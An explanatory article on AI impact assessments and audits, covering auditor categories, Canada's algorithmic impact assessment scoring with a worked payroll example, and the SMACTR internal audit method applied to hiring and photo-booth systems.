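# AI impact assessments and mandatory AI audits: what companies assess themselves and what outside auditors verify

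## What is an AI impact assessment, what is an audit, and who carries them out?

An AI impact assessment is a structured account of the effects that an AI system is likely to have on people. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually writes it, often before the system goes into service. An AI audit compares a system, or an organisation's conduct, with stated criteria and reports a finding. Both can draw on evaluations, which are tests of what a model or system does. For years companies mostly decided for themselves whether to do any of this, but some governments now require assessments or audits. Canada requires federal departments to assess their automated decision systems, and New York City requires outside audits of hiring software.

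A software company might develop a program that scores job applications and sell it to an employer, whose recruiters then read only the best-scoring ones. An impact assessment would cover whom the program affects and how, including whether a career break or a disability lowers a score, whether a person ever reviews a low-scoring application, how a rejected applicant could object, and whether the time saved justifies the risk. Several of these questions have no numerical answer.

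An evaluation would measure something, such as how often the program passes men and women. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the program passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.70. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study of New York's law, calls this figure the impact ratio. A ratio of 1.0 would mean that both groups passed at the same rate.

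An auditor would need a criterion to judge whether 0.70 is good enough. US hiring practice has long used the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The program falls short of this, and the auditor would report that. An auditor with a broader assignment might also check whether the employer told applicants about the program, or whether the thousand test applications resembled the ones the employer receives.

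| | Impact assessment | Evaluation | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Foresee effects on people and reduce the harmful ones | Measure what the system does | Establish whether a criterion is met |
| Usual timing | Before deployment, with later updates | Any stage | Often after deployment, sometimes before or at intervals |
| Usual author | The organisation that builds or uses the system | Developer, customer or outside tester | Internal team, contractor or independent body |
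| Criteria | Open-ended, sometimes with a scoring scheme | A metric, with or without a pass mark | A rule, standard or claim |
| Product | A record of risks and planned remedies | A test result | A finding, often with recommendations |

An impact assessment differs from an audit mainly in being more open-ended. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that an assessment can consider trade-offs and consequences that measurements don't capture, while an audit checks a product's behaviour against expectations specified in advance. The international standard for AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, was published in May 2025 and covers effects on individuals, groups and society (ISO, 2025). It advises organisations that develop, provide or use AI on when to assess a system themselves and what to document (IEC, 2025).

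*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a study based on interviews with ten leading figures in the field and a survey of 152 people, gives the most useful definition of an audit. It describes an AI auditor as someone who evaluates a system against specific criteria and gives findings and recommendations to the auditee (the organisation under audit), to the public, or to another body such as a regulator or a court. In practice, only 7% of practitioners said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most had built their own, so two auditors could examine the same hiring program and assess it by different measures.

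Auditors also do what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "verification", which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. If the developer of the hiring program advertises that a human reviews every rejection, an auditor can ask for the review records to check whether this is true, which testing the program's outputs could not show.

### The parties

The developer (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) knows how the program works and what data went into it. The employer (the "deployer") knows how recruiters use the scores, which matters because, as Groves notes, a system that looks fair in laboratory tests may still discriminate in use. Either party may use an internal team or hire an outside auditor to examine the system. A regulator can write the rules, carry out its own inspections or penalise those who ignore the rules. When Costanza-Chock and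 colleagues asked who should be responsible for bias in a purchased tool, 86% of respondents named both the vendor and the client.

The people an AI system is used to evaluate usually have the smallest role in assessments and audits, even though they have the most at stake. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about this in the same survey, 19 considered it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documentation of having done so. Client confidentiality may explain some of that gap, since few auditors could share documents of any kind.

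### First-, second- and third-party audits

Costanza-Chock and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Its own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to it carry out third-party audits.

Hiring software offers examples of first-party and second-party audits. Amazon abandoned a prospective hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case made headlines in 2018, but companies seldom publish the results of first-party audits. The other two examples are second-party audits. The candidate-screening company pymetrics hired the researchers Wilson and Mislove as contractors to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. Its competitor HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which relied on HireVue's documentation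 and on interviews with people inside and outside the company. The way each client presented its audit caused controversy. Pymetrics promoted its audit as a "third-party" one, although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting its results, and the company required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

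The best-known third-party example comes from criminal justice. Journalists at ProPublica, who were not hired by the company Northpointe, analysed a risk score it sold and showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Auditors further removed from the organization they audit seem to have less access but more freedom to publish. In the survey, 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, while no first-party auditor did. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, while many of the others reported being unable to. No group had more than sixteen people, so these percentages indicate little more than the direction of the differences.

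Other writers put the boundaries elsewhere, and Raji, an author of both 2022 papers, appears on two sides of the disagreement. For Raji and colleagues, a second-party auditor is a contractual counterparty, or someone whom that counterparty hires, typically checking that a supplier has kept to its contract. A third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Journalists and academics who expose a faulty system perform valuable oversight, they add, but by convention that work is not an audit. This is close to the general ISO definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces: customers and others with an interest in an organisation conduct second-party audits, while independent auditing organisations, such as certifiers, or government agencies conduct third-party ones. ISO (2025), in a draft revision of its auditing guidance, likewise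 equates first-party with internal audits and second-party with an organisation's audits of its suppliers. The same examiner can therefore change category with the definition:

| Who examines the hiring program | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Raji and colleagues | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | First party |
| A consultancy that the developer hires to audit it | Second party | Third party, if ostensibly independent | Third party, if independent |
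| An employer checking a program it is buying | Unclear | Second party | Second party |
| A journalist testing it without permission | Third party | Not conventionally an audit | Unclear |

Most of the practical confusion concerns the second row. Groves classes an audit that a company commissions from a separate organisation as "second-party". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on the EU's audit ecosystem, does the same and counts the "big four" accounting firms among second-party auditors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party much more broadly, as anyone external to the team designing, developing and deploying the system. Read literally, that definition would include a colleague from another department, though the paper offers its method as an alternative to internal governance.

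Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the categories with a four-level scale. At the first and lowest level, people review their own work. At the second, another team that answers to the same managers reviews it. At the third, the reviewer is an outside organisation that the auditee pays. At the fourth, it is an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander place most algorithmic audits labelled "third-party" at the third level. The scale is easier to apply than the labels because it depends on who chose and paid the auditor, which a reader can look up.

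### Unsettled usage

Sources are no more consistent in using the words "assessment" and "audit" than in numbering the parties. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to conduct a human rights impact assessment of its presence in Myanmar. The work was titled an assessment, but Raji and colleagues cite it as an example of a third-party audit, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites it as a firm auditing itself without clear standards.

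The German Marshall Fund warns that "audit" is ambiguous in legislation too, where it may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. It describes the conformity assessment in the draft EU AI Act as an internal audit. In that assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale. The Fund also distinguishes assessments, which measure a firm against its own goals, from audits, which measure it against somebody else's standards. By that definition, an outsider can carry out an assessment. For example, some US Federal Trade Commission privacy settlements require the company to obtain an outside review of its privacy programme. Google once submitted such a review, which suggested perfect compliance even though courts had ruled against several of its services during the period under review.

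Scholars disagree about which term is broader. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or company, so an audit is one kind of assessment. *Addressing the regulatory gap* instead lists risk assessments and conformity assessments among its five types of audit.

In accounting, and for Brundage and colleagues, a level of assurance is the degree of confidence that a conclusion deserves. Kim and colleagues instead use "assurance" for an activity, which they contrast with auditing. In their account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find out what is wrong with it. Assurance also covers the processes behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and involves working with the people responsible to improve it. They concede that other researchers have called the same activity an audit, and they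 chose the new word partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The distinction is more about attitude than method. An examiner who interviews the hiring program's developers and tests its selection rates could call the work an audit or assurance.

A stricter approach is to check whether work called an audit meets the conditions for one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of how AI components work together in larger systems, sets three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of risks at the level of the whole system. The published audits met the third condition, which was also required for inclusion in the review. Most had no external, independent auditor, and adherence to a standard was similarly weak. The review concludes that they are more like evaluations than formal audits.

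In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define explicitly what an AI audit involves, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that if the law required "audits" without defining them, disingenuous businesses would rush to supply them. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA feared that lawmakers would define the term too narrowly.

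The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK (2020) tried to clear up the confusion in *Examining the Black Box* by splitting each term in two. They divide audits into bias audits and regulatory inspections. A bias audit is a narrow test of one hypothesis, a method that comes from field experiments in which social scientists sent out identical job applications under different names. Their example is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru ran labelled photographs through three companies' face-analysis systems and found that the systems misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. A regulatory inspection is closer to a financial audit. The inspector checks a whole system against the law, and may read code and documents and speak to developers. This requires either the company's cooperation or statutory powers.

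Impact assessments divide by timing. An algorithmic risk assessment looks ahead from before deployment, as Canada's questionnaire does. An algorithmic impact evaluation looks back at what happened to a population once the system was in use. Researchers at Stanford did this for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comparing outcomes for children before and after the county's child welfare office introduced a risk score. For the hiring program, the equivalent would be a study of who got jobs before and after the employer adopted it. (This "evaluation" is a study of social effects, a much larger undertaking than a test of the program's outputs.)

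The four types describe what kind of question the examiner is asking, but they don't specify who the examiner is. A company building a hiring system may run a bias audit on itself, as the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK point out, and may have far better access than any outsider.

### Voluntary or mandatory, internal or external

Two separate comparisons run through all of this. One is whether a law requires the examination. The other is whether the organisation's own people carry it out. Each of the four combinations exists:

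- Voluntary and internal: Amazon's review of its own hiring algorithm.
- Voluntary and external: the audit of pymetrics by Wilson and Mislove, under contract to the company.
- Mandatory and internal: the questionnaire that Canadian federal departments have had to complete about their own automated decision systems since 2020.
- Mandatory and external: the independent bias audit that New York City has required of employers using automated hiring tools since 2023.

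"External" here means only that the examiner comes from another organisation, regardless of who pays. "Voluntary" means that no law required the examination, even if the company was under a lot of pressure to agree to it. Facebook, for example, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 after demands from Congress and civil rights groups.

A New York audit involves both a legal duty and an outside auditor, while Amazon's review involved neither, so either factor could explain any difference between them. Comparing Pymetrics with New York shows more clearly what a legal duty adds, because both involve outsiders examining hiring software. Canada and New York both impose a duty and differ in who does the work, but they also differ in almost everything else, from the systems covered to the questions asked. ProPublica's investigation does not belong among the four because Northpointe neither asked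 for it nor had a legal duty to undergo it.

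## How did the earlier impact assessments work, and who checked them?

Canada's questionnaire is one of the few AI impact assessments with several years of published results. The method comes from environmental law and is half a century older. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a pipeline. The agency writes the statement or supervises whoever does. It consults other agencies with relevant expertise and has traditionally published a draft for public comment. Opponents can sue, and a judge can send an inadequate statement back to the agency. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act forbids only uninformed decisions, so a judge cannot use it to stop a project merely because the statement predicts serious damage.

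Governments later adopted impact assessments for health, privacy, policing and human rights, and these had common faults. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, found several studies in which researchers complained that officials assessed a policy after making the key decisions. Some health impact assessments never reached the decision-makers because the assessors finished too late. Few governments publish a full set of their assessments, though the US does so for its environmental impact statements.

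The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The Luxembourg regulator's flowchart, CNPD's *Infographie AIPD*, gives the main triggers. One is systematic automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would probably cover the program that scores job applications. The others are large-scale use of sensitive data and large-scale monitoring of public places. The organisation that controls the data writes the assessment and must ask its data protection officer, if it has one, for advice. It must also seek the views of the people whose data it uses "where appropriate". The regulator can forbid the project, but the organisation has to consult it beforehand only if the assessment concludes that a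 high risk would remain despite the safeguards, so an organisation that underestimates the risk can miss this check.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, adapted the idea for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. An agency would disclose its automated decision systems and assess each for unfairness and bias, ideally before buying it. Outside researchers could examine the systems, and the public could comment. Anyone who thought the agency had ignored a serious problem could go to an oversight body or a court. Canada's 2019 version includes self-assessment and publication, but no public comment period and no special procedure for challenging an assessment.

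| | Who writes it | Whom the writer consults | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement | The federal agency responsible for the project | Expert agencies and, traditionally, the public | A court, if the statement is inadequate |
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation that controls the data | Its data protection officer and sometimes the people affected | The regulator, which the organisation must consult if high risk remains |
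| AI Now's proposal | The public agency using the system | Outside researchers and the public | An oversight body or court, after a challenge |
| Canada's assessment | The federal department using the system | Legal and privacy staff, plus a peer reviewer from Level II | The department's own head at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV |

### How Canada's questionnaire works

The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for Canada's federal departments. Its rules for automated decisions are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, for example by assessing a benefit application. The department completes the impact assessment questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second result.

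The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated on 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Data accounts for up to 55 of those points and impact on people and the environment for up to 52. The rest come from the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The mitigation answers, which cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, earn up to 77 points in a separate score.

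The mitigation score matters only if it reaches 80% of its maximum:

- Below 80%, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- At 80% or above, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

A department therefore needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to get the deduction, and additional points don't increase it. The current score as a percentage of 169 then determines the impact level. Because the deduction is small, it can lower a system by one level at most, and only from the bottom part of a band. A system with a raw score of 55% would drop from Level III to Level II, while one with 65% would stay at Level III.

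The instructions also tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is a weakness for risk questions, where not knowing the answer makes the system look safer.

The duties rise with the level. The table follows the directive's 2023 text:

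| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
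| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of each refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must publish the assessment, test for bias, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. In June 2025 the government amended the directive to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

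Peer review is the main outside check below Level IV. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first compares the questionnaire's answers with the department's documents, and continues only after the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The reviewer then examines data quality, fairness, privacy, security and, where access is possible, the model, but doesn't have to reproduce the system's outputs. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

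The department chooses the reviewer, pays any fee and may reject the recommendations if it gives reasons. Reviewers can come from universities, non-profits, private firms or elsewhere in government, and must disclose conflicts of interest. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's four-level scale, a paid reviewer from outside government would be at the third level, because the organisation under review selects and pays the reviewer.

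### From answers to a level

Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the federal payroll, assessed a prototype AI assistant for staff who work through old pay problems. The assistant gathers the facts of a case, compares them with the pay rules and recommends what to do, and a compensation agent decides. The department's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* lists the points for every answer, so a reader can reproduce the result:

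| Area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 8 | Public scrutiny (3), vulnerable clients (3), need for new policy authority (2) |
| Decision and impact | 15 | Use of judgement or discretion (4), partial automation (2), likely reversible effects (2), effects on health and well-being (2), five other answers (1 each) |
| Data | 31 | Audio, text, images and video (6), personal information (4), multiple sources (4), connected devices (4), links to other IT systems (4), six other answers (9 in all) |
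| Raw impact score | 54 | |

The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's older page on the tool gives maximums of 126 for raw impact and 46 for mitigation. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The mitigation score was 38. Since 38 ÷ 46 = 83%, the system qualified for the deduction.
2. 54 × 0.85 = 45.9, which rounds to a current score of 46.
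3. 46 ÷ 126 = 37%, which is Level II.

The deduction did not change the impact level, because the raw score of 54 out of 126 is 43%, which is also Level II. The data questions contributed more than half the raw score. The five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment together contributed six points. Each gave one point for "little to no impact" and two for "moderate impact". If the scale continues in steps of one, the department could have declared a very high impact on all five and still been rated Level II.

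Some of the answers are hard to accept. The department expected little to no effect on anyone's economic interests, although the tool is for employees whose pay problems have gone unresolved for more than a year. It claimed a mitigation point for keeping information in a closed system with no connection to any other, but had also said the assistant would link to other IT systems. It said it planned no recourse process for people who want to challenge a decision, yet it cleared the 80% threshold. The department would have to repeat this design-phase assessment before launch, and at Level II a peer reviewer should catch such contradictions.

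A Level I system needs neither a peer review nor a public notice. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in managing benefit claims show a raw score of 30 out of 126 and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction. This put the tool in Level I, but with three more points the department would have needed both a peer review and a public notice.

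### What completed assessments contain

Researchers have published little about the quality of completed assessments, and most of it is unfavourable. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and found that the assessment hardly discusses why the tool might produce undesirable effects. The assessment opens with yes-or-no questions that leave no room for elaboration, including whether the stakes are very high, and describes the training data only in general terms. This is one assessment, but the payroll example has a similar weakness. It describes the benefits at length but spends only a sentence or two on several of the possible harms.

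The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that departments must now explain most of their impact ratings, including which human rights frameworks they considered. They must also say whether the training data contains biases that could lead to discrimination, and how they checked.

Consultation used to earn a department at most two points, one for engaging people inside government and one for engaging people outside it. The department in the payroll assessment earned both, and the outside group it engaged was the unions. The maximum is now 10 of 77 points. A department can still go ahead without consulting the clients most affected, but it has to explain why.

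Allegheny County introduced its child welfare risk score in 2016, after a four-year process that included competitive procurement and an external ethical review. The county called this a model of responsible governance. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the process had excluded the most basic objection, that the county should not score families at all, before participation began. Professional intermediaries took part, while the families were represented mainly as data. According to an independent analysis cited in the paper, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Call workers reduced the gap to 9 points by using their own judgement, an effect that an assessment of the software alone would have missed.

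Publication has also been patchy. An article in The Conversation on Canada's proposed AI legislation counted only 18 published assessments, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024, more than four years after the directive became binding on new systems. It is unclear how many departments failed to comply, because there was no public list of the systems the directive covered. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reported that stakeholders in a 2022 consultation asked for a public register, stronger oversight, and assessments that were better and easier to find. The government released a first version of an AI register in late 2025, which officials compiled from published assessments, access-to-information requests, and answers to questions in Parliament.

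Dutch public bodies list their algorithms in a national register and state whether they have carried out a data protection assessment or a Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a Dutch method for public bodies. Outsiders who took part in the study *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) wanted to know what those assessments had found, which the register didn't show. The study warns that merely declaring an assessment may give the public a false sense of security.

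### Who can demand changes

The most developed criticism of self-assessment comes from *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which Emanuel Moss and colleagues wrote for the research institute Data & Society. The paper defines accountability as a relationship in which one party, the actor, has to explain its conduct to another, the forum, which can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. An impact assessment supplies the explanation, but the organisation that produces it isn't accountable to anyone for it unless a forum can demand changes.

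*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, a companion paper by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors construct to measure and manage harms. Who sits in the forum matters because an organisation that alone decides what counts as an impact will tend to choose things it already knows how to measure. The payroll score fits this description, since links to other IT systems added four points and possible damage to employees' finances added one.

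By this standard, Canada has a strong forum only at Level IV, where the Treasury Board must approve the system. At Level III, the head of the department that wants to use the system approves it. A peer reviewer can object but can't block the launch. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, and the directive allows penalties under Canada's financial administration law. But these powers apply to breaches of the directive, so a department that follows every step can still decide for itself that a risk is acceptable.

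The Ada Lovelace Institute designed an assessment with stronger outside scrutiny for a planned library of medical images in the UK's National Health Service. Developers who wanted the images would assess their own projects, discuss them with patients and members of the public, and submit the result to a committee that could refuse them the data. The institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on this work, calls such assessments useful for establishing accountability but cautions that several questions need answers before they are used more widely.

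A powerful forum gives the people filling in the form a reason to choose lower-scoring answers, because a high score brings a reviewer, a delay and a decision by ministers. Canada's system already creates this incentive, because the department's own answers determine how closely anyone else reviews the assessment. The remedy is probably to have somebody check the answers at every level, including Level I, where no reviewer does now.

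### The case for self-assessment

The people building a system can assess it before outsiders know it exists, while the design is still easy to change. Canada requires departments to start their assessments at the design phase, which addresses the problem of late assessments that the Scottish Government review found elsewhere. An outside auditor who arrives after launch may find a fault that would take months to remove.

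Insiders also know things that an outsider would have to discover. The payroll department had been consulting its compensation agents since October 2023 and learned that looking up information by hand was a main cause of delay. But this advantage depends on which insiders take part. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Canadian officials said that departments had often left early assessments to their IT staff and that mixed teams produced better ones.

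Completing an assessment may change how people think about a system. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Johnson and Heidari asked 38 university students to play roles such as product manager and complete one of three existing assessments for an imagined generative AI system. They found preliminary evidence that the exercise changed participants' views of the risks and of AI experts' responsibility for dealing with them. Participants also found faults in the forms and doubted how well the exercise could foresee or prevent harm. The effect could be weaker on a real team, which has a product to ship.

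The other argument for questionnaires is that they cost less than audits. A questionnaire needs no contract with an auditor and no agreement to share confidential data, so a government can require one for every system, including many that would never justify an audit. It still takes staff time, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* notes that the Dutch assessments can burden public bodies already short of resources. After piloting the FRAIA, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that organisations coordinate the work, since municipalities sometimes use the same algorithms. It also wanted clarity on how the FRAIA relates to the fundamental rights assessment that the EU's AI Act requires of some deployers.

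These advantages remain even if the department discloses the result and someone other than the author makes the final decision. The department can still write the first draft early and cheaply before having to defend it to someone else.

### Where the method stands in 2026

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 has made the method more uniform without adding an outside check. It covers when to do an assessment, how to document it, who should be responsible, which foreseeable benefits and harms to consider, and how to approve and review the result. Organisations can't be certified against it because it contains guidance rather than requirements. They can be certified against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and requires it to have a process for impact assessments. A certifier can check that the process exists and that staff follow it, which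 is much narrower than checking whether a particular system is acceptable.

Colorado tried to make assessments compulsory for private companies. Its 2024 AI act covered "high-risk" systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare. According to Alston & Bird's summary, the act required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to run a risk management programme and assess their systems every year. Deployers would have written the assessments themselves, and the state's attorney general could have demanded to see them.

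Businesses objected, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. The governor then set up a working group, and the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

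The new law drops the annual impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the duty of care. Companies must still keep records and make disclosures about automated tools that materially influence important decisions. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado repealed the assessment duty before it took effect, so no one knows whether companies would have assessed themselves honestly or whether the attorney general would have read the results.

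## How does a company's own team examine an AI system?

Canada's questionnaire relies on what a department reports about its own system. A company can have such answers checked by a separate team of its own employees, who can see the code and data and talk to the people who built the product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a detailed method for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document produced during development or the audit.

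In the method Raji and colleagues propose, the team judges the system against the company's own AI principles, such as fairness and privacy. They concede that critics find such principles vague, but they saw no formal, universal standard to use instead. They illustrate the method with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a tool that screens for child abuse, and the other, a photo booth company, wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

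| Stage | Who takes part | Main question | Evidence | Documents produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors, product team, ethics review board | Whom could the system affect, and does its purpose fit the principles? | Product requirements, declared principles, similar systems elsewhere | Social impact assessment, ethical review |
| Mapping | Auditors, engineers, product staff, managers | Who decided what, and what could go wrong? | Interviews, earlier design records | Stakeholder map, system overview, interview report, first list of possible failures |
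| Artifact collection | Auditors and the teams that hold the documents | Did the developers do and record the work expected of them? | Documentation of the model, data and design | Completed checklist |
| Testing | Auditors | Does the system fail in the ways they feared? | The system's behaviour, the collected documents | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Auditors, engineers, leadership | Which risks remain, and what should change? | Everything gathered so far | Final risk analysis, repair plan, design history file, summary report |

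### Scoping

At this stage, the auditors read the product requirements and look for similar products at the company or its competitors, but they hardly examine the software itself. They then write a social impact assessment, which covers the social, economic and cultural harms the system could cause and how severe they would be in this setting. Canada requires this kind of document on its own, whereas here it is only one of the first steps.

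An ethics review board uses the assessment to decide whether the project fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups involved, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers who have formed a first opinion whether they might come to regret it. The photo booth looks harmless at this point, since the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer, while a mistake by the child abuse tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

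### Mapping and interviews

The auditors next draw up a stakeholder map, which lists who worked on the system, what each person contributed and who is helping with the audit. They use it to decide whom to question and, if a fault turns up later, to find who can explain the decision behind it.

Internal auditors interview designers, engineers and managers. The interviews are semi-structured, so the auditors prepare questions but also follow up on the answers. Raji and colleagues compare this to ethnographic fieldwork, because the auditors want to learn how the team really works.

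Interviews can reveal the reasons for a choice, which a test can't. A test of the child abuse tool could measure how often it misses real abuse and how often it wrongly flags a family. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other, so somebody decided which was worse. That is a judgement about values, and an auditor has to ask who made it, why, and whether they realised they were making it.

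Interviews also help auditors find decisions that were reasonable separately but harmful together. Suppose the photo booth's data team trained the smile detector on photographs of celebrities because there were plenty of them. The product team then saw good test scores on those photographs and removed the manual shutter button. A customer whose smile the detector misses now can't take a picture. Each team knows only part of what caused the problem, so auditors can piece together the cause by interviewing both.

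People misremember their work, and they may describe it as tidier than it was, so an auditor asks for the records that should exist if their answers are true. If an engineer recalls testing the smile detector on older customers, the auditor can ask for the results, check that they predate the decision to launch, and see whether the test images included enough older people. The last check matters because the imaginary photo booth team uses CelebA, a real collection of celebrity photographs in which 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger. If the auditor finds no record, they should report the claim as unconfirmed.

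Records can mislead too, and then the interviews correct them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a control that is well designed and one that works in practice. Policy documents are evidence only of good design. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. The paper also cites audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. To find such gaps, auditors talk to the people who do the work, have them walk through a process step by step, and read the incident records.

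### Artifact collection

The auditors now work through a checklist of documents that the developers should have produced. Two important ones are the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, and the datasheet, which describes where the data came from and how it was collected. Drawing on experience in aerospace, Raji and colleagues advise asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk rather than asking yes-or-no questions, which encourage box-ticking. Canada's questionnaire has been criticised for using such questions.

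Documents are often scattered across teams or missing. The auditors can sometimes write the missing ones afterwards or make the product team do so, but a description written later for an audit is weaker evidence of what the team knew at the time than a note from the day of the decision.

### Testing

The auditors use a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to help choose their tests. An FMEA lists the ways a product could fail and the effects of each failure, with some ranking of how much each one matters. The auditors start the list during mapping, revise it after testing and complete it during reflection. Aerospace and car companies use FMEAs widely, and hospitals have used them since the early 1990s. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the technique for ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

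The table below applies the technique to the photo booth. The failures come from the paper's discussion of the example, but **all the scores are invented**. Likelihood and severity each run from 1 to 5, and the priority is one multiplied by the other. (Raji and colleagues themselves combine likelihood and severity into a rating of high, mid or low.)

| Failure | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Priority | Test or check |
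|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the smiles of some autistic people, or of people from cultures with other norms about smiling | The booth excludes them | 4 | 3 | 12 | Try a wide range of expressions |
| The booth stores face images without proper consent | The company misuses biometric data | 2 | 5 | 10 | Compare the storage settings with what customers agree to |
| The detector works badly for groups with few training images, such as older people | These customers get worse service | 3 | 3 | 9 | Compare error rates between groups |
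| The client treats a smile as proof that a customer is happy | The client draws false conclusions about people | 2 | 2 | 4 | Check the uses described in the model card |

If tests then showed that the detector nearly always missed older people's smiles, the auditors would raise the likelihood in the third row to 5. That row's priority would become 15, the highest in the table.

Much of the testing is adversarial, meaning the auditors choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. They would run varied family profiles through the child abuse tool and look for signs that it had learned to associate abuse with race or poverty.

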